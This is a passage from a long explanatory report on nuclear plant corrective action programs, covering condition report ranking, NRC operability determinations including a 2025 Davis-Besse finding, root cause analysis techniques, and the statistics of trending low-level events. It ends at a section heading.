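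A report could also rank higher if the problem had happened before. When an event repeated one that Xcel had already investigated, Xcel expected staff to write one report on the event and another on the failure of the earlier correction. Examples of level A included a repeated adverse trend in equipment or programs that protect the public. EPRI notes that managers sometimes order a deeper investigation of a repeat problem than its severity alone would suggest.

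At Xcel, the person assigned the work could request a higher or lower rank, or a different investigation, by adding a note with the reasons. The manager or supervisor who owned the report had to agree before the request went to the committee for approval. Both of them would have less to do if the rank fell, so they had more reason to challenge a rank that was too high than one that was too low.

The procedure for requesting a new ranking was written for the person assigned the work rather than the worker who filed the report. If the filer had recommended action but Xcel's committee closed the report to trend, the committee was supposed to make sure the filer got feedback. A filer who still disagreed could talk to a supervisor or file another report.

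No one knows how much these safeguards improve ranking. The Nuclear Energy Institute's team described practices at well-regarded plants without comparing them with plants that worked differently. It also didn't report how often the review boards changed a level. Companies could work out part of the answer from their own files. Xcel required a written note for every request to change a level and a form for every request to reduce an investigation. It could have counted how many levels went up or down and who had asked, and checked whether any of the downgraded problems came back.

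## When may degraded equipment stay in service?

The senior licensed operator on shift must decide whether the plant can keep relying on the equipment, often before the screening committee has ranked the report. This decision, called the operability determination, doesn't always match the rank. A pump may be fit for service today and still have a fault that deserves a root cause evaluation, and a blown fuse may disable a safety system but need little investigation.

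The decision has legal force through the technical specifications, the part of a reactor's license that sets its operating limits. These specifications include limiting conditions for operation, which the NRC's *Operability Guidance* defines as the lowest functional capability or performance of equipment needed for safe operation. A plant that doesn't meet one of these conditions must shut down the reactor or follow the remedial actions that the specifications permit.

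### Operable, degraded and nonconforming

Inspectors review these decisions using the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), chapter 0326 of the agency's inspection manual. Equipment is operable if it can perform its specified safety function, the one the plant's licensing documents rely on. The power, cooling water, lubrication and instruments it needs must also be able to support that function. A pump that runs perfectly is therefore inoperable if its cooling system would fail in an accident. Operability can also depend on the season, since a room of electrical equipment may need ventilation in summer but not in winter.

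NRC inspectors still use the words "degraded" and "nonconforming", but the current chapter no longer defines them. The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), an edition the agency has since replaced, defines a degraded condition as one that reduces what the equipment can do or its formal qualification to do it. Corrosion and aging can degrade equipment, as when a pipe rusts thin. The 2015 edition defines a nonconforming condition as a failure to meet a requirement that applies to the plant, or a loss of quality through poor design, testing or construction. For example, a new pipe made of the wrong steel is nonconforming even if it is strong enough.

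Both pipes may still be operable, because designers build in margins so that some loss of quality doesn't immediately stop equipment from doing its job. The 2015 edition labeled equipment that had lost some of its margin "operable but degraded or nonconforming". But the NRC recognizes no state between operable and inoperable, so an operator can't answer "unknown" and wait for the engineers.

An operability determination covers only equipment in the technical specifications and whatever that equipment needs for support. For other equipment, a plant can make a functionality assessment, which addresses a similar question but doesn't determine whether the plant complies with its technical specifications.

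### From the first judgment to the shutdown clock

Under the 2019 chapter, the senior operator presumes that equipment an operator has declared operable stays operable unless contrary information appears. A fault removes this presumption only if it clearly has a "substantive" (more than trivial) effect on the equipment's function, or would have one in an accident. Lesser faults go through the corrective action program alone. If the equipment has plainly failed, for example because it has lost power, the operator declares it inoperable and needs no determination.

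When it isn't obvious whether degraded equipment may stay in service, the operator has to weigh evidence, which can include tests, calculations, experience of similar events and engineering judgment. The operator must assume that the event the equipment is designed for will happen, so they can't justify keeping a weakened pipe support in service by arguing that an earthquake is unlikely this month. Estimates of probability can help the operator decide how quickly to settle the question, but not whether the equipment can do its job.

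The 2015 edition divided the work into two steps. The operator made an immediate determination from the best information available, without waiting for detailed studies, and sometimes recorded it only by checking a box. If the answer needed more analysis to support it, engineers followed with a prompt determination. The prompt determination had no fixed deadline, but the NRC noted that plants could often finish within 24 hours and a few hours might be appropriate for the most important equipment. The 2019 rewrite dropped the terms "immediate" and "prompt" for these determinations. Licensees now assess a condition "without undue delay", collect any missing information that could change the answer, and decide promptly.

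The requirements for the weeping valve on an emergency cooling line depend on where the water is escaping. If it is leaking past worn packing, the operator mainly has to consider whether the leak could starve the line of water or wet something important nearby. If it is leaking through a crack in the valve body, the leak violates the engineering code for such parts, and the NRC does not accept that the valve is structurally sound unless an approved method of analysis shows that it is. The rule is stricter for the parts that hold in the reactor's own coolant. The technical specifications allow no leakage through the metal of those parts, and the plant must isolate the leaking part or take the actions the specifications prescribe.

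A licensee can also keep equipment operable, or make it operable again, with compensatory measures that stay in place until the repair, such as posting a worker to open a valve that would normally open by itself. The plant should first write a procedure, train the worker, and check that the worker can reach the valve in time despite heat or radiation. The NRC doesn't accept manual action as a substitute for the automatic systems that keep a reactor within its safety limits. In the 2015 edition, it also expected faster repairs when equipment depended on compensatory measures, because needing them suggested a worse fault.

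If the operator declares the equipment inoperable, a time limit in the technical specifications begins. Many safety systems have two redundant trains, or sets of equipment, either of which can do the job. The specifications typically let the reactor run for a specified time with only one working train. If the plant can't restore the other in that time, it has to take the next action in the specifications, which may be to shut down.

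The NRC has ruled out some ways of delaying the start of the clock. When a pump's test results fall outside the acceptable range, the licensee must declare the pump inoperable as soon as someone recognizes this, without first taking time to analyze the data. It may recalibrate the instruments and repeat the test only after making the declaration, unless an instrument was obviously malfunctioning during the test.

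A licensee that expects to run out of time can ask for a license amendment. If there isn't time for that, it can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce the limit for the moment. The agency reserves this for unusual cases, such as when a shutdown would bring no safety benefit or would strain the grid during severe weather.

### Who has to prove what?

In 2015 the NRC's standard of proof was a "reasonable expectation" that the equipment could perform its safety function, and since 2019 it has been "reasonable assurance". Both editions of the guidance call for a high degree of confidence but not certainty, and both allow equipment to stay in service when its chance of failure has risen somewhat. Neither edition gives a number for the confidence required or for the acceptable increase in the chance of failure.

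The NRC gave an example in 2015 of how demanding the standard could be. An emergency diesel generator passes its monthly test, which lasts a few hours, but vibration readings from a bearing suggest that the generator would break down before completing the 30 days of running that the plant's safety analysis relies on. The licensee should reassess the generator's operability at once, even though it might pass several more tests.

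At first, the burden of proof falls on anyone who doubts that the equipment is operable. An inspector's question or concern doesn't remove the presumption of operability, and an inspector who challenges an operator's determination should bring credible technical evidence that the licensee hasn't already assessed, such as a bearing temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual that the operator overlooked. Once a substantive effect is apparent, the burden moves to the licensee, which must supply a further basis for keeping the equipment in service or declare it inoperable. Because uncertainty counts against the licensee only after the process begins, the licensee has a reason to keep doubtful cases out of it.

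The entry test was looser in 2015, when a degraded, nonconforming or unanalyzed condition required a determination if it called operability into question. The NRC met with the Nuclear Energy Institute to discuss entry criteria the year before the rewrite, and the meeting papers included the institute's draft guidance (NRC, 2018).

The shutdown clock adds to the pressure to find equipment operable. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day it is shut down. An operator who wrongly declares a pump inoperable may cause that loss within days, and everyone at the plant will know why, while one who wrongly declares it operable will probably face no consequence unless an accident, a later test or an inspector exposes the mistake. This difference can influence a close call even when everyone is honest, because people tend to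 look harder for evidence that supports the answer they want.

The rules offer some protection against the temptation to call degraded equipment operable. Engineers may prepare the analysis, but a licensed operator on shift has to approve it, and the written basis must be clear enough for a specialist to follow. The records are weakest in the cases where people are most tempted, because when the operator concludes that the equipment can still be presumed operable, how much staff write down depends on the plant's own procedures.

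The industry's recorded argument for "reasonable expectation" was mostly about usage. According to *Summary of August 1, 2019, Meeting Between the NRC Staff and NEI* (Otto, 2019), NEI told the NRC that licensees used that term more often and that guidance for inspectors should reflect this. The NRC kept "assurance" but told inspectors that they might encounter "expectation". NEI had raised a different objection to an earlier draft. In *Preliminary Comments on draft Regulatory Issue Summary 2004-XX*, Davis complained that the NRC had mixed the functionality of other equipment with the operability of equipment in the technical specifications. The 2019 rewrite removed functionality from the chapter.

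Design margins and the risks of shutting down make a stronger case for accepting less than certainty. If every departure from a code made equipment inoperable, plants would shut down over missing paperwork and slightly thinned pipes that could still do their job. Shutting down also disturbs a reactor that is running steadily, and avoiding unnecessary disturbances of this kind is one of the NRC's grounds for enforcement discretion. These are good reasons to tolerate some doubt about equipment that someone has evaluated, but much weaker reasons to skip the evaluation.

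The regulator also finds open standards hard to apply consistently. The NRC issued guidance on operability in 1991 partly because its staff had applied the concepts differently during inspections.

### The 2025 finding at Davis-Besse

A mistake at Davis-Besse, the plant with the corroded vessel lid, shows how a licensee can decide whether equipment is operable without making a formal operability determination. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2025) describes a test, due every 18 months, that calculates how fast water flows through the reactor. The result must fall between two limits. If the flow is too low, steam may blanket the fuel rods during an upset and keep the water from cooling them properly. If it is too high, the rising water could lift the fuel assemblies out of place. The technical specifications include the minimum but not the maximum, which is called the core lift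 limit.

In May 2022 the licensee noticed that the calculated flow was rising, though still within both limits, and began to investigate. At the next test, in April 2024, the result from one of two measurement channels exceeded the core lift limit. Staff filed a condition report, and the plant's procedure then set three questions. A determination was necessary only if the answer to all three was yes:

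1. Does the condition affect equipment in the technical specifications?
2. Does it have a functional impact, including under abnormal conditions that the design must withstand?
3. Is that impact substantive?

The licensee answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so it never reached the third. It pointed out that coolant chemistry showed no sign of damaged fuel and that other instruments showed acceptable flow, and it suspected that the temperature readings used in the calculation had drifted. The licensee concluded that there was reasonable assurance that the fuel would continue to perform its function, and made no operability determination.

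In May 2025, NRC inspectors decided that the second and third answers should both have been yes. Their main objection concerned the drifting temperatures. The plant calculates the flow from the heat the water carries and how much its temperature changes, so an error in the temperatures causes an error in the flow. To use invented figures, if the water warms by 50 degrees as it passes through the reactor but the instruments show 49, the calculated flow will be about 2 percent too high. Such an error would explain the breach of the maximum, but it would also mean that the true flow was closer to the minimum than the test result. The licensee had used the suspected error to dismiss the breach of the maximum without checking how it affected the margin above the minimum.

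Its other evidence, that the fuel was undamaged in normal operation, also had a gap. It did little to show whether the fuel would stay in place during an upset that hadn't happened, and the second question expressly covered such conditions. The NRC does accept the absence of symptoms as evidence in some cases, for example when a part that has failed elsewhere is hidden inside a machine.

The reasoning was also circular. The licensee used "reasonable assurance" as grounds for not starting an operability determination, but that is the conclusion the determination is supposed to reach. The procedure made this easy, because someone already convinced that the equipment will work can hardly answer that a fault has a functional impact.

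The inspectors rated the finding Green. They found that the licensee had failed to follow its own procedure but had not violated NRC requirements. They faulted the licensee for the missing evaluation but did not conclude that any equipment had been inoperable. The licensee planned to revise the core lift analysis. The revision might show that the fuel can tolerate a higher flow, but it wouldn't by itself settle whether the temperature readings had drifted. In the same inspection, the inspectors judged the corrective action program generally effective, including at sending faults for operability review.

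### How often do these judgments fail?

Calculating how often determinations are wrong requires both the number inspectors reviewed and the number they found wrong, so a single finding isn't enough. The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), in effect since July, requires inspectors to review at least 13 determinations or functionality assessments a year for a one-reactor site and at least 17 for most two-reactor sites. Across about 54 sites, that is more than 700 a year, enough for a useful estimate if someone pooled the results.

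A year in which inspectors find no errors means much less for a single plant. If one determination in 20 were wrong, and inspectors picked 13 at random and caught every error in them, they would have about an even chance of finding none. In practice, they focus on the equipment that matters most to risk. This makes better use of their time, but their results don't represent all determinations. Counting published findings would also understate the errors, because inspectors document only errors they consider more than minor.

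Under the procedure, inspectors check whether the licensee has looked beyond the obvious symptoms, because a narrow focus or an optimistic assumption can undermine the justification. The Davis-Besse error fits this description, but an inspector who sampled only completed determinations there would have found nothing to review. The NRC therefore also tells inspectors to look through shift logs, urgent work orders and deferred modifications for conditions that should have led to a determination but didn't. Inspectors at Davis-Besse found the omission by reading the condition report, 13 months after the test.

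## How well does root cause analysis work?

After operators decide whether equipment can stay in service and the committee ranks the report, investigators look for the cause of the problem. *Application and Selection of Nuclear Event Investigation Methods, Tools and Techniques* (Ziedelis and Noel, 2012), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists more than 20 tools for this. Investigators use a few of them, including event and causal factor charts, barrier analysis and change analysis, in almost every investigation. They use fault trees and the "why" staircase less often.

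### One pump, five techniques

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, A and B. During a quarterly test, pump A stops after 40 minutes because a bearing has overheated and seized. A mechanic had replaced that bearing nine weeks earlier. The original supplier no longer made the part, so an engineer had approved a substitute, which came packed with a different grease. The mechanic topped it up with the grease named in the work instruction, but the two greases were incompatible, and the mixture softened and leaked out. At the start, the investigators know only that the pump stopped and that one bearing is badly burned.

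Investigators might begin with a **fault tree**. They write "pump A stops" at the top and list below it everything that could have stopped the pump, such as a power loss, a motor fault, a false shutdown signal or a seized bearing. They divide each branch into possible causes and cross out those that the evidence rules out. An "or" joins causes that could each have caused the failure alone, and an "and" joins causes that had to occur together. In this example, the bearing seized because the grease leaked out and the temperature alarm was set too high to warn anyone in time. Correcting either fault would have saved the bearing, so it makes little sense to look for one true cause.

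Fault trees suit equipment failures, but Ziedelis and Noel describe them as a way to find direct causes, and the method works only if the team thinks of all the possibilities. This tree ends at the mixed grease and doesn't show how it got there.

An **event and causal factor chart** shows events in order, with the conditions that contributed to each. The investigators place the engineer's approval in March on the same chart as the mechanic's repair in June, and see that nobody revised the work instruction in between. Drawing a full chart takes time and practice. One investigator told Ziedelis and Noel that people sometimes use it only as a timeline. Investigators can also easily leave out a long-standing condition that has no date, such as an overworked engineering group.

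For **change analysis**, the investigators compare the failed job with one that went well, perhaps the last bearing replacement on pump B. They find three differences: a new mechanic, a night shift and a new supplier. Only the supplier matters, but the other two are easier to notice, so an investigator may settle for one of them. The technique can also miss gradual changes, and it does not work for a job nobody has done before.

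**Barrier analysis** covers the defenses that should have prevented the failure or caught it early:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Engineering review of the substitute | The engineer checked size and load but not grease |
| Work instruction | It named the grease for the old bearing |
| Mechanic's check | The new bearing had no label naming its grease |
| Test run after the repair | It lasted 15 minutes, too short for the bearing to overheat |
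| Temperature alarm | Its setting was too high |

Listing the barriers is quick, and each weak one suggests a repair. But an investigator who doesn't know the equipment well may leave some out, and the list doesn't show why the barriers were weak.

The **"why" staircase** is the simplest technique. The investigator keeps asking why:

1. Why did the pump stop? A bearing seized.
2. Why did it seize? Its grease had leaked out.
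3. Why did the grease leak? The mechanic had mixed two incompatible greases.
4. Why did he mix them? The work instruction named the old grease.
5. Why was the instruction out of date? The engineer who approved the new bearing didn't check its grease.
6. Why didn't she check? Managers had removed that question from the review checklist to clear a backlog of parts requests.

The staircase shows one answer to each question, but a different investigator could answer the fourth with "he hadn't had training on greases" and arrive at a different root cause. Ziedelis and Noel call the technique highly subjective and note that it's hard to know when to stop. They recommend using it to question causes that investigators have found in other ways.

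An apparent cause evaluation of this failure would probably stop at the third or fourth answer, which is enough to repair the pump and correct the instruction. A root cause evaluation should reach the fifth and sixth, which usually takes several techniques.

### Where else could it happen?

Investigators also have to find out how far a problem extends. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Problem Identification and Resolution for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009) defines "extent of condition" as the extent to which the same condition exists in other equipment, processes or programs. For a significant condition adverse to quality, the review should also cover where the same cause may exist, which investigators often call the "extent of cause".

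In the example, the extent of condition includes every bearing that might contain mixed grease. Pump B comes first because if it has the same fault, the plant may have no reliable emergency cooling pump. The extent of cause is every substitute part that engineers approved with the shortened checklist, including seals and relays that contain no grease.

An investigation that stops early therefore also narrows the search for related problems. If the recorded cause is "mechanic used wrong grease", staff will look at other greased bearings and have no reason to check the relays. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, mentors at Millstone graded each root cause report on the description of the event, the causes, the corrective actions and a fourth area that included the extent of condition.

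### Studies of investigators

The Joint Research Centre's comparison of methods is based mostly on the opinions of people who use them. Ziedelis and Noel sent a 47-question questionnaire to 79 plants, regulators, research bodies and individual experts, mainly in the European Union. They received 22 usable replies from 13 countries. Only one reply came from the United States, and six of the 22 respondents left important questions unanswered.

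Respondents scored the methods from 1 to 5. The most widely used, the Human Performance Enhancement System, combines several of the basic tools and averaged 3.64 for overall effectiveness among 11 raters. Others scored 4 or more, but often from only one or two raters, and some respondents gave high marks on almost every criterion. Some scores are hard to reconcile. For example, task analysis, which compares how someone did a job with how they should have done it, scored 5 for overall effectiveness but only 2 for setting out causal relationships. Ziedelis and Noel say they had too little data for statistical analysis.

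Ziedelis and Noel conclude that thoroughness matters more than the choice of method, and that any of the methods can give good results when skilled investigators use it. This judgment is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The survey can't show which method works best, because nobody had several teams investigate the same event by different methods and compared the results.

The survey is more useful as a description of how investigations are staffed and run. The average team had about six people. In 19 of 21 replies, a typical team included specialists from the departments involved, but only four replies mentioned psychologists or human factors experts, and only one mentioned outside experts. Most investigators had formal training, usually a workshop of three to five days. Investigations averaged about 33 days, close to the 30 that Xcel allowed, but ranged from three to 100 days. Teams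 spent about 62 percent of that time collecting and analyzing information and only 16 percent working out what to do about the problem.

Respondents said they took part in an average of 15 investigations a year, and one reported 80. Ziedelis and Noel suspected that many of these were really apparent cause evaluations. They estimated that a plant can do three to five thorough root cause evaluations a year, or ten at most. That is far fewer than the 90 or so top-class reports a year that EPRI's split implies for a plant logging 9,000. The lower estimate may be too pessimistic, though, because one source for it is an article from a company that sells root cause training and software.

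Plants also rarely changed their methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started a research project in 1998 to evaluate the strengths and limitations of the methods then in use. More than ten years later, respondents had used the same methods for an average of 14 years, and 17 of 18 knew of no plan to replace them. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) reported that Sweden's nuclear industry had used a single method since the 1990s.

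*Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph, 2002) examined the quality of investigations more directly. At three nuclear plants, the researchers studied 27 teams that had to report to managers on causes and corrective actions. They surveyed the team members and the managers who received the reports, and coded the analyses and recommendations in the reports. The reports varied in depth and creativity. Better ones tended to come from teams with more training and experience, and from teams with more varied work backgrounds.

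With only 27 teams, these links could have other explanations. A plant might, for example, give its most experienced investigators more time. The study also relied on ratings and coded reports, so it can't show whether the better reports prevented more failures. Still, the teams in the European survey drew heavily on the departments where the problem had occurred, and the results suggest they could improve by adding an experienced person from another department. This would cost much less than adopting a new method.

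If experience matters, doing very few root cause evaluations can make them worse, because investigators get out of practice. McGuire's managers ordered extra evaluations partly to prevent this.

### Do investigators stop too soon?

Ziedelis and Noel describe the classic mistake of stopping too soon, in which a team finds the technical fault, links it to an error by a worker or junior manager, repairs the part, retrains the person and considers the matter closed. *Identifying Organizational Deficiencies Through Root-Cause Analysis* similarly describes investigators as normally stopping once they identify the human or hardware failure, and extends the analysis to the plant's work processes.

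Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a root cause. One common definition covers only causes that managers can fix. Suppose the plant's managers shortened the checklist because company headquarters had cut the engineering staff. They can restore the checklist but not the staff, so the team can stop at the checklist under this definition. Ziedelis and Noel object that such definitions lead investigators to look below management, when the root cause often lies in management itself. They prefer to define a root cause as the most fundamental reason for an event, one whose removal would minimize the risk of a repeat.

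The narrower definition makes practical sense, because a plant can't carry out a corrective action beyond its power. "Most fundamental" also doesn't give investigators a clear stopping point. Ziedelis and Noel acknowledge the view that there is always one more cause to find. But a cause that the plant can't fix may still be worth recording, because somebody at headquarters may be able to fix it.

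Practitioners also complain about critics who judge investigations as if the right answer were known. A presentation from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, includes the lesson "There is no Answer Key!" The complaint is fair, because it is easy to identify the cause the first team missed after a second failure. But EFCOG concedes in the same presentation that the department often criticizes the contractors' analyses for lacking rigor, and that the contractors can't always back up their analyses.

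The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) revised its standard list of cause codes to push investigators further. The descriptions of several groups of codes now prompt analysts to look for connections between human errors and management systems. The department also removed the examples of possible corrective actions. Lists can help an inexperienced investigator, but Ziedelis and Noel warn that people may assume the right answer is on the list and stop when they find one that fits.

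Nobody seems to have measured how often nuclear investigators stop too soon. Ziedelis and Noel's view deserves some weight because they based it on the survey, earlier research and conversations with experienced investigators.

### Retraining the mechanic

Critics also say that plants are too quick to retrain people and rewrite procedures. Randall Noon, who led root cause teams at Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska, gives an example in Efficient Plant's *Why Some Root-Cause Investigations Don't Prevent Recurrence* (2007). Cleaners moved a heavy, lead-lined box on a tall cart with small wheels, and it overturned. They hadn't called a supervisor, despite a sign telling them to. The easy response was to reprimand them and strengthen the training, which was cheap and matched what other plants had done. But the cart was still top-heavy and could tip over again at the edge of a carpet.

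Noon accepts that training could make another accident less likely. How much it helps depends on how often people move the cart. If the cart tips once in 100 moves and training cuts this to once in 500, the chance of at least one accident over 200 moves falls from 87 percent to 33 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ and 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). That is a large improvement for the money, but a wider, lower cart could almost eliminate the risk.

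A change to a procedure can still be the right remedy. The plant with the failed pump has to correct its work instruction, or the next mechanic will mix the greases again. Restoring the missing question to the engineers' checklist is also a procedural change, and it addresses a deeper cause. But it relies on busy engineers to answer the question properly every time. The plant could rely on them less by having its purchasing software hold each substitute part until an engineer enters the grease it needs, or by buying sealed bearings that mechanics never have to grease.

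Apparently no one has published a count of how many corrective actions at nuclear plants consist of retraining or new procedures. Carroll and colleagues found that managers answering a questionnaire gave higher ratings to reports with stronger corrective actions. This is some evidence that managers don't simply want the cheapest remedy, though they may rate a report highly without being willing to pay for what it recommends.

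### Causes that managers accept

Managers usually review an investigation before it becomes final. According to Ziedelis and Noel, IAEA guidance limits this review to checking that the draft is accurate. They say that in practice the review often changes the outcome, because managers may reject uncomfortable causes as "unacceptable". Their survey only weakly supports this, since 20 of the 22 respondents said they could investigate free of pressure. Of the other two, one described managers rejecting unwelcome findings, and one declined to explain, writing that such a question should be anonymous. The true number of investigators under pressure could be higher, because some may not report it in a signed questionnaire.

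Noon describes how investigators can feel pressure without anyone giving an order. A senior manager guesses the cause on the first day because he once saw something similar at another plant. The team looks for evidence that he is right, finds some and stops. Other investigators favor a cause because managers will readily accept its remedy, or they soften the wording of a finished report. Noon parodies such wording by calling a fire a "minor oxidation-reduction reaction that was temporarily unsupervised". Softer wording can lead to a weaker remedy, because managers may not support an expensive repair for a problem that sounds trivial.

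He recommends looking for evidence that would prove the favored explanation wrong. In one case, after a small electronic part failed and put an emergency diesel generator out of service, investigators X-rayed the part and found that the manufacturer had not properly attached its core. In the pump example, a manager who blames the new mechanic should expect bearings greased by experienced mechanics to be sound. If the team opens one and finds the same softened grease, the manager's explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

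There is also a case for involving managers early, because they control the money and staff, and a correct report won't prevent anything if nobody acts on it. Carroll and colleagues treated reports partly as a way for teams and managers to reach a shared understanding and negotiate a plan, and found them only partially effective at this. A management sponsor like those at McGuire can get a team the help it needs, but can also define the problem before the team has gathered the evidence.

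Managers have good reason to negotiate over the remedy, which they have to weigh against other work, but much less reason to negotiate over the cause. A plant can keep the two separate by recording the cause as the team found it and requiring a manager who rejects a corrective action to explain why in writing.

### Does the problem come back?

Root cause analysis is meant to stop problems from recurring, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they recur afterward. Ziedelis and Noel write that even major events still recur, perhaps with increasing frequency, but they give no rate. A problem can also recur after a correct analysis if the plant chooses a weak remedy or never carries it out. In a summary of planned research on review teams at nuclear and chemical plants, Carroll gave misunderstood problems and poorly implemented changes as reasons plants fail to improve.

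Some time after completing a corrective action, plants conduct an effectiveness review to check whether it worked. Millstone's six-month check was one such review. A team of senior managers evaluated each department's review, but six months is a short time to judge whether an action has prevented a rare failure.

Suppose pump bearings at a plant fail once every five years on average. Even if the corrective action did nothing, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no failure in the next six months (e^(−0.5/5) ≈ 0.90). That chance would fall to 5 percent only over a period of 15 years. For a problem this infrequent, six months without a recurrence is therefore almost no evidence that the corrective action worked.

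The reviewer can learn much more by checking whether the remedy changed how people work. Suppose engineers using the old checklist overlooked the grease in one of every four substitute bearings they approved. If the reviewer examines 20 approvals made with the new checklist and finds no such mistake, the remedy has probably worked, because the chance of that result without any improvement is about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰).

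The industry could also pool its results. If each of about 54 sites did five root cause evaluations a year, the industry would have 270 to follow up, and a repeat rate of 10 percent would produce 27 cases to study. But the count would depend on how each plant had described the first failure, as it does with the legal duty to preclude repetition. A plant that had blamed the pump failure on the mechanic would treat an unsuitable substitute relay as a new problem. Unless the sites reviewed the causes again, those with the shallowest investigations could report the fewest repeats.

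## Can trending find what ranking misses?

Most condition reports never lead to an investigation, so their main remaining use is as data. The IAEA's *Trending of low level events and near misses to enhance safety performance* (2005) gives an example of how a plant might divide its effort for one reactor: fewer than six full investigations a year, up to 60 partial ones, about 600 problems to correct, and about 6,000 low-level events to trend.

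Trending can reveal a weakness that causes many small problems, but it is much less likely to catch a single serious report that the screening committee ranked too low. If the committee mistakes a cracked valve for worn packing, the report adds one to that month's count of packing leaks, and an increase from two to three won't look unusual.

### Coding and counting

Trend codes can also record why a problem happened. The IAEA's 2005 report includes a set of cause codes in 17 families, from communication (A) to influences outside the organization (Q). In one of its examples, a worker repacks a valve on a steam line that nobody has properly isolated, and steam burns his hands. The event gets seven codes from four families, including codes for the missing written instructions and for the supervisor's failure to discuss the job with him.

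Two careful people could easily code this event differently. The worker wasn't wearing the right protective equipment, and the IAEA codes this as F.3, "error detection practices not used". But D.2.a, the code for industrial safety equipment, seems to fit at least as well. The choice is harder for a report closed to trend, because nobody has investigated the cause and the coder has to infer it from a few sentences.

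In 2012, the IAEA's *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants* recommended giving every report a code for what happened and, if the cause is known, a separate code for why. It warned that too many codes can delay the discovery of a trend, because each code gets few reports, and that too few make trends hard to interpret. At Bruce Power in Canada, coordinators from the plant's departments assigned the first codes at a daily meeting.

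Analysts then look for codes that deserve attention. In a Pareto analysis, they sort the codes by number of reports, pick the few that account for about 80 percent of the total, and plot those over the past six to 12 months. This finds the most common problems, which may not be the most dangerous. The IAEA notes that managers may accept many lighting faults, but even a few problems with controlling the nuclear reaction need prompt attention.

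A control chart compares each month's count with the code's history. The analyst calculates the average monthly count over a period such as six months, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts vary. Under the rule in the IAEA's 2005 report, the analyst should look more closely at any count more than two standard deviations from the average.

Managers see the results at regular intervals. Palo Verde, in Arizona, produced a quarterly trend report in 2000 and used it to help choose a "Top Ten" list of issues for managers, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. By 2012, Entergy's plants were producing monthly and quarterly reports, based mostly on low-level events. NRC inspectors also review trends twice a year.

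### How long does the alarm take?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant codes an average of two reports a month as packing leaks, and that seven or more in a month set off an alarm. If the leaks occur independently, the number of reports in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* reports is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the average. In a normal month, the chance of an alarm is about 0.45 percent.

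If a bad batch of packing doubles the true rate to four leaks a month, the chance of seven or more in a month rises to only 11 percent, so the alarm takes about nine months on average to go off (1/0.11). By then the plant has had about 36 leaks, twice the usual number.

A lower alarm level would sound sooner, but the plant has other codes to watch. If it has 300 codes like this one, all at their normal rate, chance alone will produce false alarms every month:

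| Alarm level | Average wait after the rate doubles | False alarms a month from 300 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.7 months | 16 |
| 6 or more | 4.7 months | 5 |
| 7 or more | 9 months | 1.4 |

The two-standard-deviation rule would set the alarm at five, because the standard deviation here is about 1.4 and 2 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.8. Analysts would then have about 16 false alarms to check each month and might start dismissing them too quickly. The IAEA says its formulas won't suit every situation and tells analysts to discuss doubtful trends with people who know the work.

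Counting by quarter helps a little. With an alarm at 13 reports a quarter, false alarms fall to about 0.9 a month, and the average wait falls to about seven months if the rate doubles at the start of a quarter. A plant can also miss a trend by updating its average too often. If it always uses the latest six months, then six months after the rate doubles, the average will be about four reports a month and the bad packing will look normal on the chart.

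Wrong codes do more damage. Suppose coders put half of the packing leaks under other codes. The recorded rate is then normally one a month, so the plant sets the alarm at five a month, which gives a similar rate of false alarms. When the true rate doubles, the recorded rate rises from one to two. The chance of an alarm is then about 5 percent a month, and the average wait is about 19 months, long enough to run from one refueling outage to the next. The IAEA's 2005 report urges plants to make sure different people code events consistently, but it gives no figures on how often they do. Software that searches the wording of reports could make plants less dependent on the codes.

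### Has the plant changed, or the reporting?

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them people report. If workers start reporting 80 percent of packing leaks instead of 40 percent, the count doubles even if the number of leaks stays the same.

Reports can increase severalfold when reporting becomes easier or safer, even if operations have not become more dangerous. When a two-reactor plant in India replaced paper forms with a web form, low-level reports rose from a few hundred a year to a few thousand, according to the IAEA. After Denmark changed its law to let aviation staff report confidentially and without punishment, the country's air traffic service received 40 to 50 reports a year of aircraft coming too close together, up from about 15.

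An analyst can easily recognize the effect of a new form or law because it raises the counts for many codes at once. A change that affects only one code is harder to spot. The IAEA gives the example of a plant that adds a code for "change management" and tells everyone about it. Departments start using the code, and its count rises even if the plant is managing change as well as before.

A fall in reports can be more dangerous, because it looks like good news. Workers may have stopped reporting after a manager punished someone, or the plant may have moved minor problems into another system. The IAEA's 2012 guide therefore treats an unexpected lack of reports from a department as a trend that may need action.

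Companies tend to interpret their own numbers favorably. In World Nuclear News' *UK regulator charts progress of event reporting*, EDF Energy, which ran 15 British reactors, said its level of reporting reflected a "healthy culture of openness". A high count could also mean that the plants had many problems. The company also said that events with safety implications had fallen since 2009, which is better evidence of improvement because serious events are harder to leave unreported.

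Defect counts also depend on how much equipment a plant has to maintain. *Improvement of Corrective Action Program (CAP) in Decommissioning Plant* (Uesaka and Murakami, 2024) covers Japanese plants that were being decommissioned. Equipment defects fell 46 percent, from about 480 to 260 a year, but the number of systems that staff had to maintain fell from about 200 to 110, so the rate stayed at about 2.4 defects per system. A chart of the raw counts would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

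Plants can check a trend against evidence that doesn't depend on workers' willingness to file reports. Failed tests and unplanned shutdowns are hard to overlook, so if these hold steady while workers report more problems of other kinds, reporting has probably changed more than the plant has. At San Onofre, in California, departments compared trends in their reports with what managers saw when they watched people work. To check a trend in packing leaks, an engineer could walk through the same rooms every month and count the leaking valves.

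### From a cluster to a common cause

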